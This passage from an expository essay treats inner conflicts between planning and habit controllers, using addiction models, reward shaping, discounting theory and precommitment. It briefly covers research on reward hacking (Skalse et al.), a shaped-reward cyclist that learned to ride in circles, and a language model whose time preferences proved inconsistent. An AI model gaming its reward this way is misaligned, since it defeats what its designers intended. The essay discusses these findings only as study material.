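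Redish thought real values were highly unlikely to grow for ever, since the body adapts to drugs. In one variant, each use of the drug reduces the effect of every reward and every surge by 1 per cent. In the example above, the guaranteed increases would then total at most 1. But other rewards would shrink too, and after 100 uses a food worth 2 would count as only 0.73.

### Rats and the second cue

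In blocking, a rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. The model makes the unusual prediction that a drug that always leaves a positive prediction error should teach the rat about the light as well.

In the first test, in 2007, Panlilio and colleagues found ordinary blocking with cocaine, contrary to Redish's model. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suggested that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but tends to reduce the activity of the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases their bursts of activity. The distinction is reasonable, but Redish had built his model on assumptions about cocaine.

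Jaffe and colleagues gave 134 rats either food or nicotine as a reward. Over ten daily sessions, some rats received a first cue together with the reward, while others received the two separately. All the rats then had four sessions in which a second cue came with the reward. Finally, the rats could press a lever to turn on the second cue, and the researchers measured that lever's share of all presses. With food, the share was 0.59 for rats that had received the first cue with the reward and 0.69 for the others, which indicates that the first cue blocked learning about the second. With nicotine, the shares were 0.57 and 0.55, so there was no sign of blocking.

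The lack of a difference supports Redish only weakly. The nicotine rats that should have learned most easily about the second cue pressed for it no more than expected by chance, so there was no learning for the first cue to block.

Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven nicotine rats that had responded most strongly to the first cue. Their share of presses was 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, compared with 0.92 and 0.66 for eight similar food rats. Only the food rats' drop was statistically significant. But with seven animals, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance, and the analysis had no comparison group of strong responders for whom the first cue had been uninformative. Redish (2021) describes the result in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* as normal blocking in most nicotine rats and none in the strong responders, "exactly as predicted". The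 published figures show no blocking in the nicotine group as a whole, so they don't support such a clear division.

Other predictions have also had mixed results. The model predicts two bursts of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug itself, whereas a natural reward would leave only the first. Researchers have observed both, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain. An experiment by Marks and colleagues in 2010 is stronger evidence against the model. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under Redish's rule, the remaining lever should have gained value with every dose, however small, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction.

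Redish responds that most animals that take drugs are not addicted, and that his model may describe only the minority that lose control. Rats will press more times for a dose of cocaine than for saccharin, but most choose saccharin when offered both. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) reports that rats value cocaine less than researchers had thought. Redish points out that the minority that choose cocaine will also cross an electrified floor to get it. He suspects that the number of presses reflects a habit system, that the direct choice reflects a planning system, and that the two systems value cocaine differently.

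Restricting the theory to a minority of animals is plausible, since most people who try drugs don't become addicted either. It also makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers can identify the vulnerable animals before seeing the result.

Later theorists have changed the rule instead. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), by Dezfouli and colleagues, has the brain measure every reward against a baseline that rises with long exposure to the drug. This change lets the model account for blocking with cocaine and for long-term users' greater impulsivity towards other rewards.

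A broader criticism is that dopamine alone cannot explain addiction. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) cites mice that lack dopamine and still come to prefer cocaine, and rats that choose the company of another rat over a drug even after long use. Rats given larger doses of cocaine also wait longer between them, as if keeping the drug at a steady level, and many people recover without treatment. These findings are hard to explain if addiction is only a runaway cached value. Redish never claimed that it was. His 2004 paper describes the dopamine surge as one of several effects of drugs, and by 2021 he regarded addiction as a symptom with many possible causes. A teenager who smokes because he wrongly thinks it will make him attractive has a mistaken model of the world, and an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs is planning.

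### Mistakes that addicts foresee

In economics, *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) gives a different account, in which the drug affects whether people consult their values at all. Its premises are that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they understand this and manage it.

*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), an earlier version of the theory, explains this with two modes of decision-making. In the "cold" mode, people consider all their options and the consequences. A cue, such as a familiar bar, may switch them into the "hot" mode, where their attention narrows to the drug and its high, so they take the drug regardless of their preferences. Past use makes this switch more likely, and people in the cold mode take that into account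 when deciding what to do.

Suppose that an evening at the bar is worth 1, that using the drug there does harm worth 4, and that the bar triggers the hot mode with probability p. Going is then worth

1 − 4p

and staying at home is worth 0. A new user with p = 0.1 expects to gain 0.6 and goes. A few months later, when p has risen to 0.4, the same person expects to lose 0.6 and stays at home. The person's preferences have not changed, and neither has the pleasure of the evening. This is the same reason for commitment that a sober agent has to avoid the whisky.

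In this example, a tax of 1 per use makes someone already in the hot mode poorer without stopping them from using the drug. The tax reduces use only by making the person more cautious in the cold mode, where they now stay at home once p exceeds 0.2 instead of 0.25. Bernheim and Rangel find that banning a drug can be better than taxing it, and that in some circumstances the government should even subsidise it although people use too much.

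They support the theory with evidence about failed attempts to quit. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to give up completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. Cues also seem to matter, since soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less often than other young male addicts of the time once they were home, where less reminded them of the drug. Addicts also check into clinics, and some take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink alcohol.

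Bernheim and Rangel report that treatment with disulfiram, which makes people ill if they drink, reduces relapse. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the theory, because the threat of illness would not stop people who ignored every consequence in the hot mode. People in the hot mode must still respond to some consequences, perhaps those that are immediate and unpleasant enough.

### Whether the drug gives habit a new objective

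Another reading is that craving brings its own aims. Bernheim and Rangel contrast their theory with the work of George Loewenstein, who assumes that people in a hot state maximise a different, "false" utility function. Both theories can explain why addicts relapse and why they check into clinics, but they have opposite implications under the full-information test. If the hot mode is a failure of attention, removing the error also removes the drug use, and nobody gains from locking the addict in, whereas the conflict remains if the hot mode has its own utility function.

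Recovering addicts who are craving a drug are less likely to give in, at least for a while, when reminded of consequences they already know. This supports the first theory, because a system that gave those consequences no weight should not respond to a reminder. The evidence isn't decisive, since the reminder might work by returning control to the planner while the other system still favours taking the drug.

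Redish's learner is easier to judge because its learning rule is stated explicitly. The drug's real reward in the example is 1, and a learner with the true values would choose the food, which is worth 2. The disagreement is therefore one of estimation, but experience makes this error worse. The rat that overvalued a lever needed 16 bad pellets to correct its estimate, whereas each use of the drug increases the overvaluation. Only uses without the surge would reduce it. If something blocked the surge after 500 uses, the cached value would fall from 5.77 to below 2 within 15 more uses. Redish warns that this simple decay describes real animals poorly, because they readily resume old behaviour.

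The habit system eventually overvalues the drug even if we count the surge as part of what it maximises. The drug is then worth 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to that system, so it should still choose the food. For any larger fixed bonus b, the cached value still eventually exceeds 1 + b. To keep calling the learner correct, we would have to increase the bonus after every use, and its choices would then define its objective.

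This argument applies only when the cached value grows without limit. In the variant where the surge fades, the value settles at a finite level, and an observer could mistake the surge for a fixed bonus, as with the pigeon's pecks.

A drug that changed the reward itself would create a real conflict of interest. Suppose the drug's reward is 2.5 for the learner and 1 for the planner, and food is worth 2 to both. If food replaces the drug, the planner gains 1 and the learner loses 0.5. Further learning by either controller doesn't change these figures.

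### Changes in reward that make no difference

Controllers with different rewards do not always have different interests. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, for instance, only changes the units.

Adding the same amount to the reward at every step can change which policy the agent prefers when some policies end sooner than others. It makes no difference if the agent goes on forever, because every policy then gains the same total. But the near branch of the fork ends after one step and the far branch after two. If the amount is −6, the near branch is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and the far branch is worth −6 + 0.9 × (10 − 6) = −2.4. The agent now prefers the bush because the walk there has fewer penalized steps.

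Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger class of harmless changes. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the potential Φ of a state on arrival and loses it on leaving. Over a whole path, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state if the potential is 0 where the path ends. Every action available in the starting state loses this same amount, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

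If the orchard has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0, walking from the fork to the orchard gives an immediate reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and picking the fruit gives 10 − 5 = 5. The far branch is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before.

Such "shaping" can still help a learner. At the fork, giving the two controllers different rewards ends their disagreement sooner. The learner preferred the near branch for two rounds with the original reward. With the shaped reward, its cached values after one round are 2.25 for the far branch and 2.00 for the near one, so it agrees with the planner from the start.

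If the agent didn't lose the potential again when it left a state, the extra reward could take over its behaviour. Ng and colleagues describe a simulated cyclist that other researchers had rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles. They also prove that for any added reward that isn't potential-based, there is some world in which it changes the best policy.

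### How much a small difference can matter

Suppose now that two rewards differ by at most ε on any step. Over an endless run, the totals for the same policy can differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

The value of any action can therefore differ by no more than this between the two controllers. For them to recommend different actions, one action has to lose its lead and the other has to overtake it. The most that can happen is that the first falls by ε/(1 − γ) and the second rises by the same amount. So by either controller's measure, its own favourite can be better than the other's by at most

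2ε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.2. If the planner's best action leads by more than that, a fully informed controller with the other reward will choose the same action. The limit grows with the horizon, reaching 2 at γ = 0.99 for the same ε.

The formula covers the worst case, and the actual margin is often wider. At the fork, the planner prefers the far branch by 5, so the formula guarantees agreement as long as the rewards differ by less than 0.25 per step. But the walk lasts at most two steps, so the second controller's reward would have to be about 1.72 higher on the near branch and 1.72 lower on both steps of the far branch before it preferred the bush.

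An arbitrarily small difference in reward can produce a conflict. If the planner's two best options are almost equal, a tiny change in reward can reverse their order for the other controller. But the planner then gains almost nothing by taking the choice away from the other controller. Even if the other controller controlled the agent from then on, following the best policy for its own reward, the planner's total loss would stay within the same limit of 0.2.

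Estimation errors limit the loss in a similar way. If each cached value is wrong by at most 0.1, the action with the highest cached value is at most 0.2 worse than the best action. A reward difference of 0.01 allows the same loss at γ = 0.9. Someone who sees an agent lose 0.2 therefore cannot tell from the size of the loss whether the agent has made a mistake or is serving another interest.

An agent with these errors could lose even more over time, because a loss of 0.2 at every step adds up to 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. The informed controller with a slightly different reward can't lose that much, because its whole plan is the best one for a reward that never differs from the planner's by more than 0.01.

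Redish's surge can reverse choices that an equally large error in a reward could not. Adding 0.1 to a single reward can reverse a choice only if the alternative was better by less than 0.1. A surge that keeps the drug's prediction error at 0.1 or above eventually makes the learner choose the drug over any finite reward, provided that the learner keeps sampling the drug.

### Rewards that can never be at odds

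In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues looked for pairs of rewards that never conflict. They call a pair "hackable" if switching from one policy to another could raise the agent's expected total under one reward while lowering it under the other. Their concern was designers who train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want, but the definition also applies to the rewards of any two controllers.

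Very few pairs pass this test. If the agent may follow any policy, including those that choose partly at random, two rewards can avoid conflict only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Much as with menus that include gambles, this is because an agent can reach almost any point between two outcomes by mixing actions in different proportions.

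Suppose a second controller agrees with the planner at the fork except that it values the bush at 5 instead of 4. Both rank picking the fruit first, the bush second and leaving the orchard empty-handed last. But if the agent would toss a coin in the orchard to decide between picking and leaving, the average value of going there is 4.5, so the planner prefers the orchard and the second controller prefers the bush.

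Skalse and colleagues also show that different rewards can be compatible if the agent has only a limited set of policies. These two rewards would be compatible if the agent could not toss coins. The full-information test is even more lenient because it compares only what each controller would recommend. Both would recommend picking the fruit, so neither gains from a fence, and their disagreement over coin tosses doesn't affect the result.

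The two controllers already have different rewards, but a storm could make them disagree for the first time. If the agent now finds fruit on only half its visits to the orchard, the far branch is worth 4.5 to both controllers. The planner would still go to the orchard, and it gains 0.5 from a fence across the near branch. The second controller would go to the bush, and it loses 0.5 from the same fence.

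## A patient planner and a short-sighted learner

At the fork in the path, the learner's lower discount factor was enough to create a conflict of interest with the planner, although both received the same reward. Whether a difference in horizon creates a conflict depends on the choice the two face.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait three steps for a reward of 2. With discount factor γ, waiting is worth 2γ³, which equals 1 when γ is about 0.794. A planner with γ = 0.9 values waiting at 1.46 and a learner with γ = 0.8 values it at 1.02, so both wait. A learner with γ = 0.7 values waiting at 0.69, so it takes the smaller reward. If that learner is in charge, a fence that blocks the smaller reward gains the planner 0.46 and loses the learner 0.31. These are the true values for each controller, so more experience would not change what either prefers.

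The two controllers choose differently only if their discount factors lie on opposite sides of the threshold, which rises with the delay. The table compares the planner, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the learner, with 0.8, as the delay to the reward of 2 increases.

| Delay before the 2 | Worth at 0.8 | Worth at 0.9 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.02 | 1.46 | both wait |
| 4 steps | 0.82 | 1.31 | planner waits, learner takes the 1 |
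| 5 steps | 0.66 | 1.18 | planner waits, learner takes the 1 |
| 6 steps | 0.52 | 1.06 | planner waits, learner takes the 1 |
| 7 steps | 0.42 | 0.96 | both take the 1 |

An experimenter who tested this agent only with delays of two and ten steps would find no conflict at all.

Over a long run, a small difference in horizon can matter more than a small difference in reward. If no reward is larger than 1, the totals for the same policy at discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 can differ by up to

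1 / (1 − 0.91) − 1 / (1 − 0.90) ≈ 1.11

Two controllers that both use 0.90 would need rewards that differ by 0.11 at every step to be that far apart.

### The Blackwell discount factor

In a world with many choices, each choice has its own threshold. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that with finitely many states and actions, a single policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which the set of best policies stops changing. If two informed controllers share a reward and their discount factors are both above this point, they have no conflict of interest anywhere in that world. When the only choice is between 1 now and 2 after three steps, the Blackwell discount factor is 0.794.

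Such a point exists because the value of any fixed policy is one polynomial in γ divided by another. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, so it is either 0 everywhere or 0 at only finitely many discount factors. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, their ranking stops changing beyond some discount factor. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that, by the same argument, the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy.

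The same policy can be best in several separate segments. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives 1 immediately. Another gives nothing at first, then 6 after one step and a loss of 8 after two, so it is worth

6γ − 8γ²

The value of waiting is 0.88 at a discount factor of 0.2, 1.12 at 0.4 and 0.72 at 0.6. Controllers at 0.2 and 0.6 therefore take the reward of 1, while a controller at 0.4 waits for the 6. The controller at 0.2 gives the 6 too little weight to wait for it, and the one at 0.6 gives the loss enough weight to avoid it. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best policy can switch back and forth like this any even number of times, at any chosen discount factors, even with only two actions. The gap between two discount factors is therefore a poor measure of how much the controllers will disagree.

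Their example includes a third action that ties with taking the immediate reward of 1 at a discount factor of exactly 0.75 and is worse at every other discount factor. This puts the Blackwell discount factor at 0.75, although taking the 1 is an optimal choice from 0.5 upwards. The full-information test does not count a tie as a conflict, so controllers can be in complete harmony below the Blackwell discount factor.

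In some worlds the Blackwell discount factor is very close to 1. A choice between 1 now and 1.001 a step later is enough to raise this threshold to 0.999. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) bounds it using the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. The paper cites earlier results showing that, with n states, 1 / (1 − threshold) can be of the order of 2^(n/3). For 60 states that is about a million, which would put the threshold near 0.999999. In such a world, a planner with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learner with one of 0.999 could still have different optimal policies, though both seem very patient.

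The threshold matters in practice when designers discount rewards to make a system faster. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that above such a threshold, the best policy is the one that takes the fewest steps among the most accurate policies. Below it, the best policy may give up accuracy to finish sooner. Suppose a quick guess is right 90 per cent of the time and five more steps of reasoning make the answer certain. The extra steps are worth taking only if γ⁵ is above 0.9, so the discount factor γ must be above 0.979.

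### Steady controllers in an inconsistent agent

If the agent averages the two controllers' values instead of putting one controller in charge, it can behave in a way that neither controller would. Suppose it gives equal weight to controllers with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and has to choose between a reward of 1 at some time and a reward of 1.3 one step later. The controller at 0.5 always prefers the earlier reward, because when that reward is available now, the later one is worth only 0.65 to it. The controller at 0.9 always prefers to wait, because it values the later reward at 1.17.

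When the 1 is available now, the average value of waiting is 0.91, so the agent takes the 1. When both rewards are five steps further away, the averages are

sooner: (0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵) / 2 = 0.311

later: 1.3 × (0.5⁶ + 0.9⁶) / 2 = 0.356

The agent now prefers to wait. If nothing binds it to that plan, it will abandon the plan when the smaller reward comes close.

The reversal happens because the difference in value between waiting and taking the smaller reward shrinks with distance at a different rate for each controller. When the smaller reward is at hand, waiting is worth 0.35 less than taking it for the controller with a discount factor of 0.5, and 0.17 more for the one with 0.9. Five steps earlier, these differences are 0.011 and 0.100. If an agent only adds up its controllers' values, its choice therefore depends mostly on the patient controller when the rewards are distant and on the impatient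 one when the smaller reward is at hand.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) give a similar example with a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. If each gets 10 units of enjoyment today, the combined value is 20, and if each gets 15 units tomorrow, it is 19.5, so they take the 10. With both options a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and they prefer to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of the utilities of people with different discount factors has this bias towards the present.

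The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), states that if members of a group differ at all in their discount factors, every method of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time unless it ignores unanimous preferences or lets one member dictate the choice. Voting has a different problem, since it can produce cycles in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Jackson and Yariv (2014) suggest that a single person may also behave like a group of motives with different horizons, which would explain why people who seem sensible about next month are impatient about today. In their laboratory study, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. This shows that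 people who try to be fair to people with different horizons end up inconsistent, but it doesn't show that their own impatience comes from competing motives.

### Keeping to the plan

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the impossibility depends on an unstated assumption. They distinguish three properties. An agent is time consistent if the plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. It is time invariant if it ranks future options the same way whatever the date. Its preferences are stationary if delaying two options equally never changes which one it prefers. Any two of these properties imply the third.

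An agent that averages discount factors cannot be stationary, as the example with 1 and 1.3 shows. It can still be time consistent if it gives up time invariance by changing the weights of its controllers as time passes. Each controller's weight has to be proportional to

starting weight × (discount factor)^(steps since the start)

If the controllers with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 start with equal weights, their shares of the total weight after five steps are about 5 and 95 per cent. When the reward of 1 arrives, the agent values waiting for the reward of 1.3 at 1.14, which is more than 1, so it waits as planned.

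Under this solution, the short-sighted controller has less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight after 20 steps, so the agent is patient for almost every purpose. The agent's choices also depend on when its plan began, so two agents in the same situation, with the same controllers, could choose differently because one started earlier.

Millner and Heal defend the shifting weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later Ada, who is impatient, has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner who applied equal weights afresh would now have a reason to give Ada some of Bertha's savings, even though the first division already allowed for everything that has happened since. This argument is persuasive for two people with separate property, but less so for two controllers in one agent, which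 can't divide the future between them and act separately.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar solution starting from reinforcement learning. In his example, the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses each day between work and play. One objective gives a reward of 0.5 for a day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives 0.3 for a day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

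| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the agent faces the same table the next day, so it plays again, and this repeats forever. By choosing the best plan every morning, it ends up following the worst of the four. If it could remove play from its options on all later days, it would get 3.20 by today's measure instead of 1.00.

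Pitis proves that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can remove this problem in general. He requires that the agent handle gambles consistently, keep to its plans, be indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good under every objective, and give every objective some weight. When two prospects are equally good under the first objective, only the second matters, so the agent must discount as the second does. By the same argument, it must discount as the first does when the prospects differ only under the first. The agent would then need two discount factors at once, which is impossible with such a reward.

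Letting the reward depend on the past solves this problem. After a day of play, Pitis multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. On the second morning, working for ever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. One more day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent works. It only has to remember one extra number for each objective, rather than its whole history.

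A consistent agent of this kind keeps acting on its first-day preferences. Pitis considers this a serious drawback and proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", in which the weights gradually return towards their current starting values. He tests it on an agent that gradually comes to value occasional play. Measured by the agent's first-day preferences, the result is worth 3.200 when those preferences fully determine later behaviour and 2.635 when they have no influence on it. Keeping 90 per cent of the accumulated weights at each step gives 3.105 and still lets the agent adopt its new tastes later.

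None of these schemes removes the conflict of interest between the objectives. The play objective assigns 0.5 to a single day of play and 1 to playing forever, so removing work from the available options would still raise its score. The weights determine how much the play objective loses and when.

### Committing in advance

An agent that foresees its own reversal has the reason for commitment that Strotz described. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish, whose theory of addiction appeared earlier, asked whether a reinforcement learner could acquire this behaviour from experience. Their starting point was a model of how animals discount. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built an agent from many small learners, each with its own discount factor, and let it act on their average. If the discount factors are spread evenly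 between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is

∫ γᵗ dγ = 1 / (1 + t)

This is a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. It fits the choices of people and animals better than any single discount factor does.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, then gave an agent made of 1,000 such learners a choice between a reward of 10 after one step and a reward of 50 after 50 steps. With hyperbolic discounting, these rewards are worth 10/2 = 5 and 50/51 ≈ 1, and the agent took the smaller one about 5.2 times as often as the larger. A hundred steps earlier, the agent could either keep that choice open or enter a situation that offered only the larger reward. At that distance, the smaller reward is worth about 0.10 and the larger about 0.33, and the agent committed to the larger reward 2.3 times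 as often as it kept the choice open.

No learner in the model reversed its preference. The learners that preferred the smaller reward also preferred to keep the choice open, and the commitment would leave them worse off. They had less influence at the earlier point because a 100-step delay had reduced their values to almost nothing. Since every learner had reached the true values under its own discount factor, their disagreement is a conflict of interest within a single habit system, with no planner involved.

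Three rival models of hyperbolic discounting could not produce commitment because they discounted hyperbolically only over a single step or in a world without choices, so their preferences did not reverse over a longer sequence. The successful model predicts that commitment becomes more attractive as the larger reward grows and moves further away, and that impatient agents need a long gap between the commitment and the temptation in order to commit. Experiments by Rachlin and Green in 1972 and Ainslie in 1974 found similar behavior in pigeons. Some birds that preferred a small early reward would disable it in advance if they could, and they did so more readily when the choice was further off.

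Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, describe a second route to commitment that is closer to the case of a patient planner and a short-sighted learner. A deliberative system with a longer horizon might dominate early on, and a habit system with a short horizon might dominate at the moment of choice, when it is more certain. The deliberative system would then remove in advance the option it predicts the habit system will choose, much as Brocas and Carrillo's forward-looking system imposes rules on the short-sighted one.

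The two routes lead to different predictions about when an agent will commit. With rewards of 1 and 1.3 and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the averaging agent still prefers the sooner reward when it is one step away, and favours commitment only when that reward is at least two steps away. An agent that hands control from planner to learner would commit at any point while the planner was still in charge.

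However, a reversal followed by commitment does not prove that the controllers have different horizons. Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out that an inborn pull towards a reward within reach could have the same effect. The planner commits without difficulty far from the reward, where the pull is absent, but the pull determines the choice close up, as it did for the pigeon that pecked away its food.

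### A donut today and kale tomorrow

In Peysakhovich's model, a fast system and a slow system differ in both horizon and reward. His example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The fast system gets a reward of 1 from the donut and 0 from the smoothie, while the slow system gets −1 from the donut and 1 from the smoothie. The slow system makes the choice, but overruling the fast one incurs a control cost of ψ times the reward that the fast system gives up.

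If the dieter will eat the snack now, the donut is worth −1 and the kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the dieter picks kale as long as ψ is no more than 2. If the dieter chooses now but eats tomorrow, each system discounts by its own factor, γ₁ for the fast one and γ₂ for the slow one. The donut is then worth −γ₂ and the kale γ₂ − ψγ₁, which raises the limit on ψ to

2γ₂ / γ₁

With γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.9, the limit is 3.6. A dieter with ψ = 3 therefore eats the donut today (−1 for the donut, −2 for kale) but orders kale for tomorrow (−0.6 for kale, −0.9 for the donut).

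In this example, the systems conflict because their rewards differ, and the dieter reverses a choice because the systems' discount factors differ. If the discount factors were equal, both limits would be 2 and the dieter would never reverse a choice, but the systems would still want different snacks. If only the discount factors differed, both systems would want the same snack, since both snacks arrive at the same time and discounting only scales their values. Peysakhovich notes that an earlier model, unlike his, gave both systems the same utility function and different discount rates.

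His model also shows that the short-sighted system can be the one that gains from a smaller menu. Suppose the dieter can pay today to have kale available at lunch tomorrow. If ψ is above 2, the dieter wouldn't eat the kale, so it isn't worth buying. If ψ is below 2, the dieter would eat it and the short-sighted system would be worse off, so the two systems disagree today about whether to buy it.

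To extend the model to longer plans, Peysakhovich has to specify what the fast system expects to happen next. If it expects the slow system to keep overruling it, the dieter ends up maximising the slow system's value plus ψ times the fast system's value. This is the weighted sum that Jackson and Yariv studied, so the dieter's choices are inconsistent over time in the same way. Choices that only affect the distant future follow the slow system almost entirely, while choices about today reflect both systems.

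### Fifteen donuts

Two controllers with the same reward can have the dieter's conflict if their horizons differ. Suppose that a donut gives 1 now and does harm worth 2 five steps later, and that kale gives 0. A controller with a discount factor of 0.9 values the donut at 1 − 2 × 0.9⁵ = −0.18, and one with a discount factor of 0.5 values it at 1 − 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.94. The first therefore prefers kale and the second prefers the donut, so an observer could easily conclude that their rewards differ.

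Peysakhovich gave the two systems different rewards on the grounds that a model-free learner would miss a harm so far in the future. We can use the example to test this. If the learner starts with cached values of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, as at the fork, and each step between the donut and the harm is a separate state, then each donut eaten spreads the harm's effect on the cached values one state further back.

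| Donuts eaten | Cached value at γ = 0.9 | Cached value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 15 | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| True value | −0.18 | 0.94 |

After five donuts, neither learner's cached value reflects the harm, and the two values are identical. The patient learner keeps eating until after the 15th donut, when its cached value falls below 0 and it switches to kale without help from a planner. The short-sighted learner has also learned of the harm by then, but gives it so little weight that it will never switch.

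If the learner and the planner have the same discount factor, the learner ignores a distant harm because it hasn't yet learned about it, as the first discussion of the dieter suggested. With 50 steps between the donut and the harm, the learner would learn nothing about the harm from the first 50 donuts. Its behaviour at the tenth donut therefore can't be used to tell whether it is slow to learn or short-sighted, since either kind of learner would eat the donut.

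### Patient agents that look impatient

A planner can look short-sighted for a similar reason. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), describe an agent that does not discount at all but can forecast the future only with noise. It knows that its forecasts are noisy, so it pulls each one towards what is typical. If the typical reward is 0 and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, its estimate of a reward u is on average

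u / (1 + kt)

where k is the variance that each step adds, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. This is the same hyperbola that Kurth-Nelson and Redish obtained from a crowd of learners with different horizons.

With k = 0.5, the agent values a reward of 2 three steps away at 2/2.5 = 0.8 on average, so it usually takes a reward of 1 now instead. If both rewards are five steps further away, its average estimates are 0.29 for the smaller and 0.40 for the larger, and it prefers to wait. The agent is impatient and reverses its choices, yet it would wait in both cases if its forecasts were exact.

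This agent has no reason to commit in advance. It expects its later forecasts to be better than its present ones, because the rewards will be closer, and it expects to use them for the same purpose. Like any agent that makes the best use of what it knows, it has nothing to gain from giving up an option, though someone who already knew the true rewards could help it by removing the smaller one. By contrast, the averaging agent with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 would commit in advance in the equivalent position.

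Gabaix and Laibson also predict that such agents will seem more patient when they have more experience or more time to think. A controller that really had a discount factor of 0.5 would not become more patient as its forecasts improved.

Some agents plan with a short horizon on purpose. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Nan Jiang and colleagues show that a planner with a poor model can earn more reward by using a lower discount factor than the one its designers use to evaluate it. Suppose the designers use 0.95, and the planner can take a reward of 1 now or try a second option. Its model, based on a few trips, predicts that the second option will bring a reward of 3 after ten steps, but it actually brings nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, the planner values the second option at 1.80 and chooses it. With 0.7, it values that option at 0.08 and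 takes the reward of 1, which is the better choice when evaluated at 0.95. If the prediction had been right, the shorter horizon would have reduced its return by 0.80, so the best horizon lengthens as the model improves.

This makes a discount factor in a program harder to interpret than a reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the discount factor represents a preference for early rewards in some applications, while in others programmers add it only to reduce noise or stabilize learning. A planner that uses 0.7 because its model is poor, and would return to 0.95 with a better one, has an estimation problem. If the programmers fixed the value at 0.7 permanently, the planner would still take the 1 over a certain 3 even with a perfect model, so it would have a conflict of interest with any controller at 0.95, whatever the programmers' reason for the setting.

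Measured patience can also be too unstable to count as an objective. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. But the small model they studied most closely often ignored a deadline. When only a payment due in six months could arrive before the deadline, the model chose one due in ten years about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. The study did not look for a second controller, so it is relevant here only as a warning against inferring a time horizon from a few choices.

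### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

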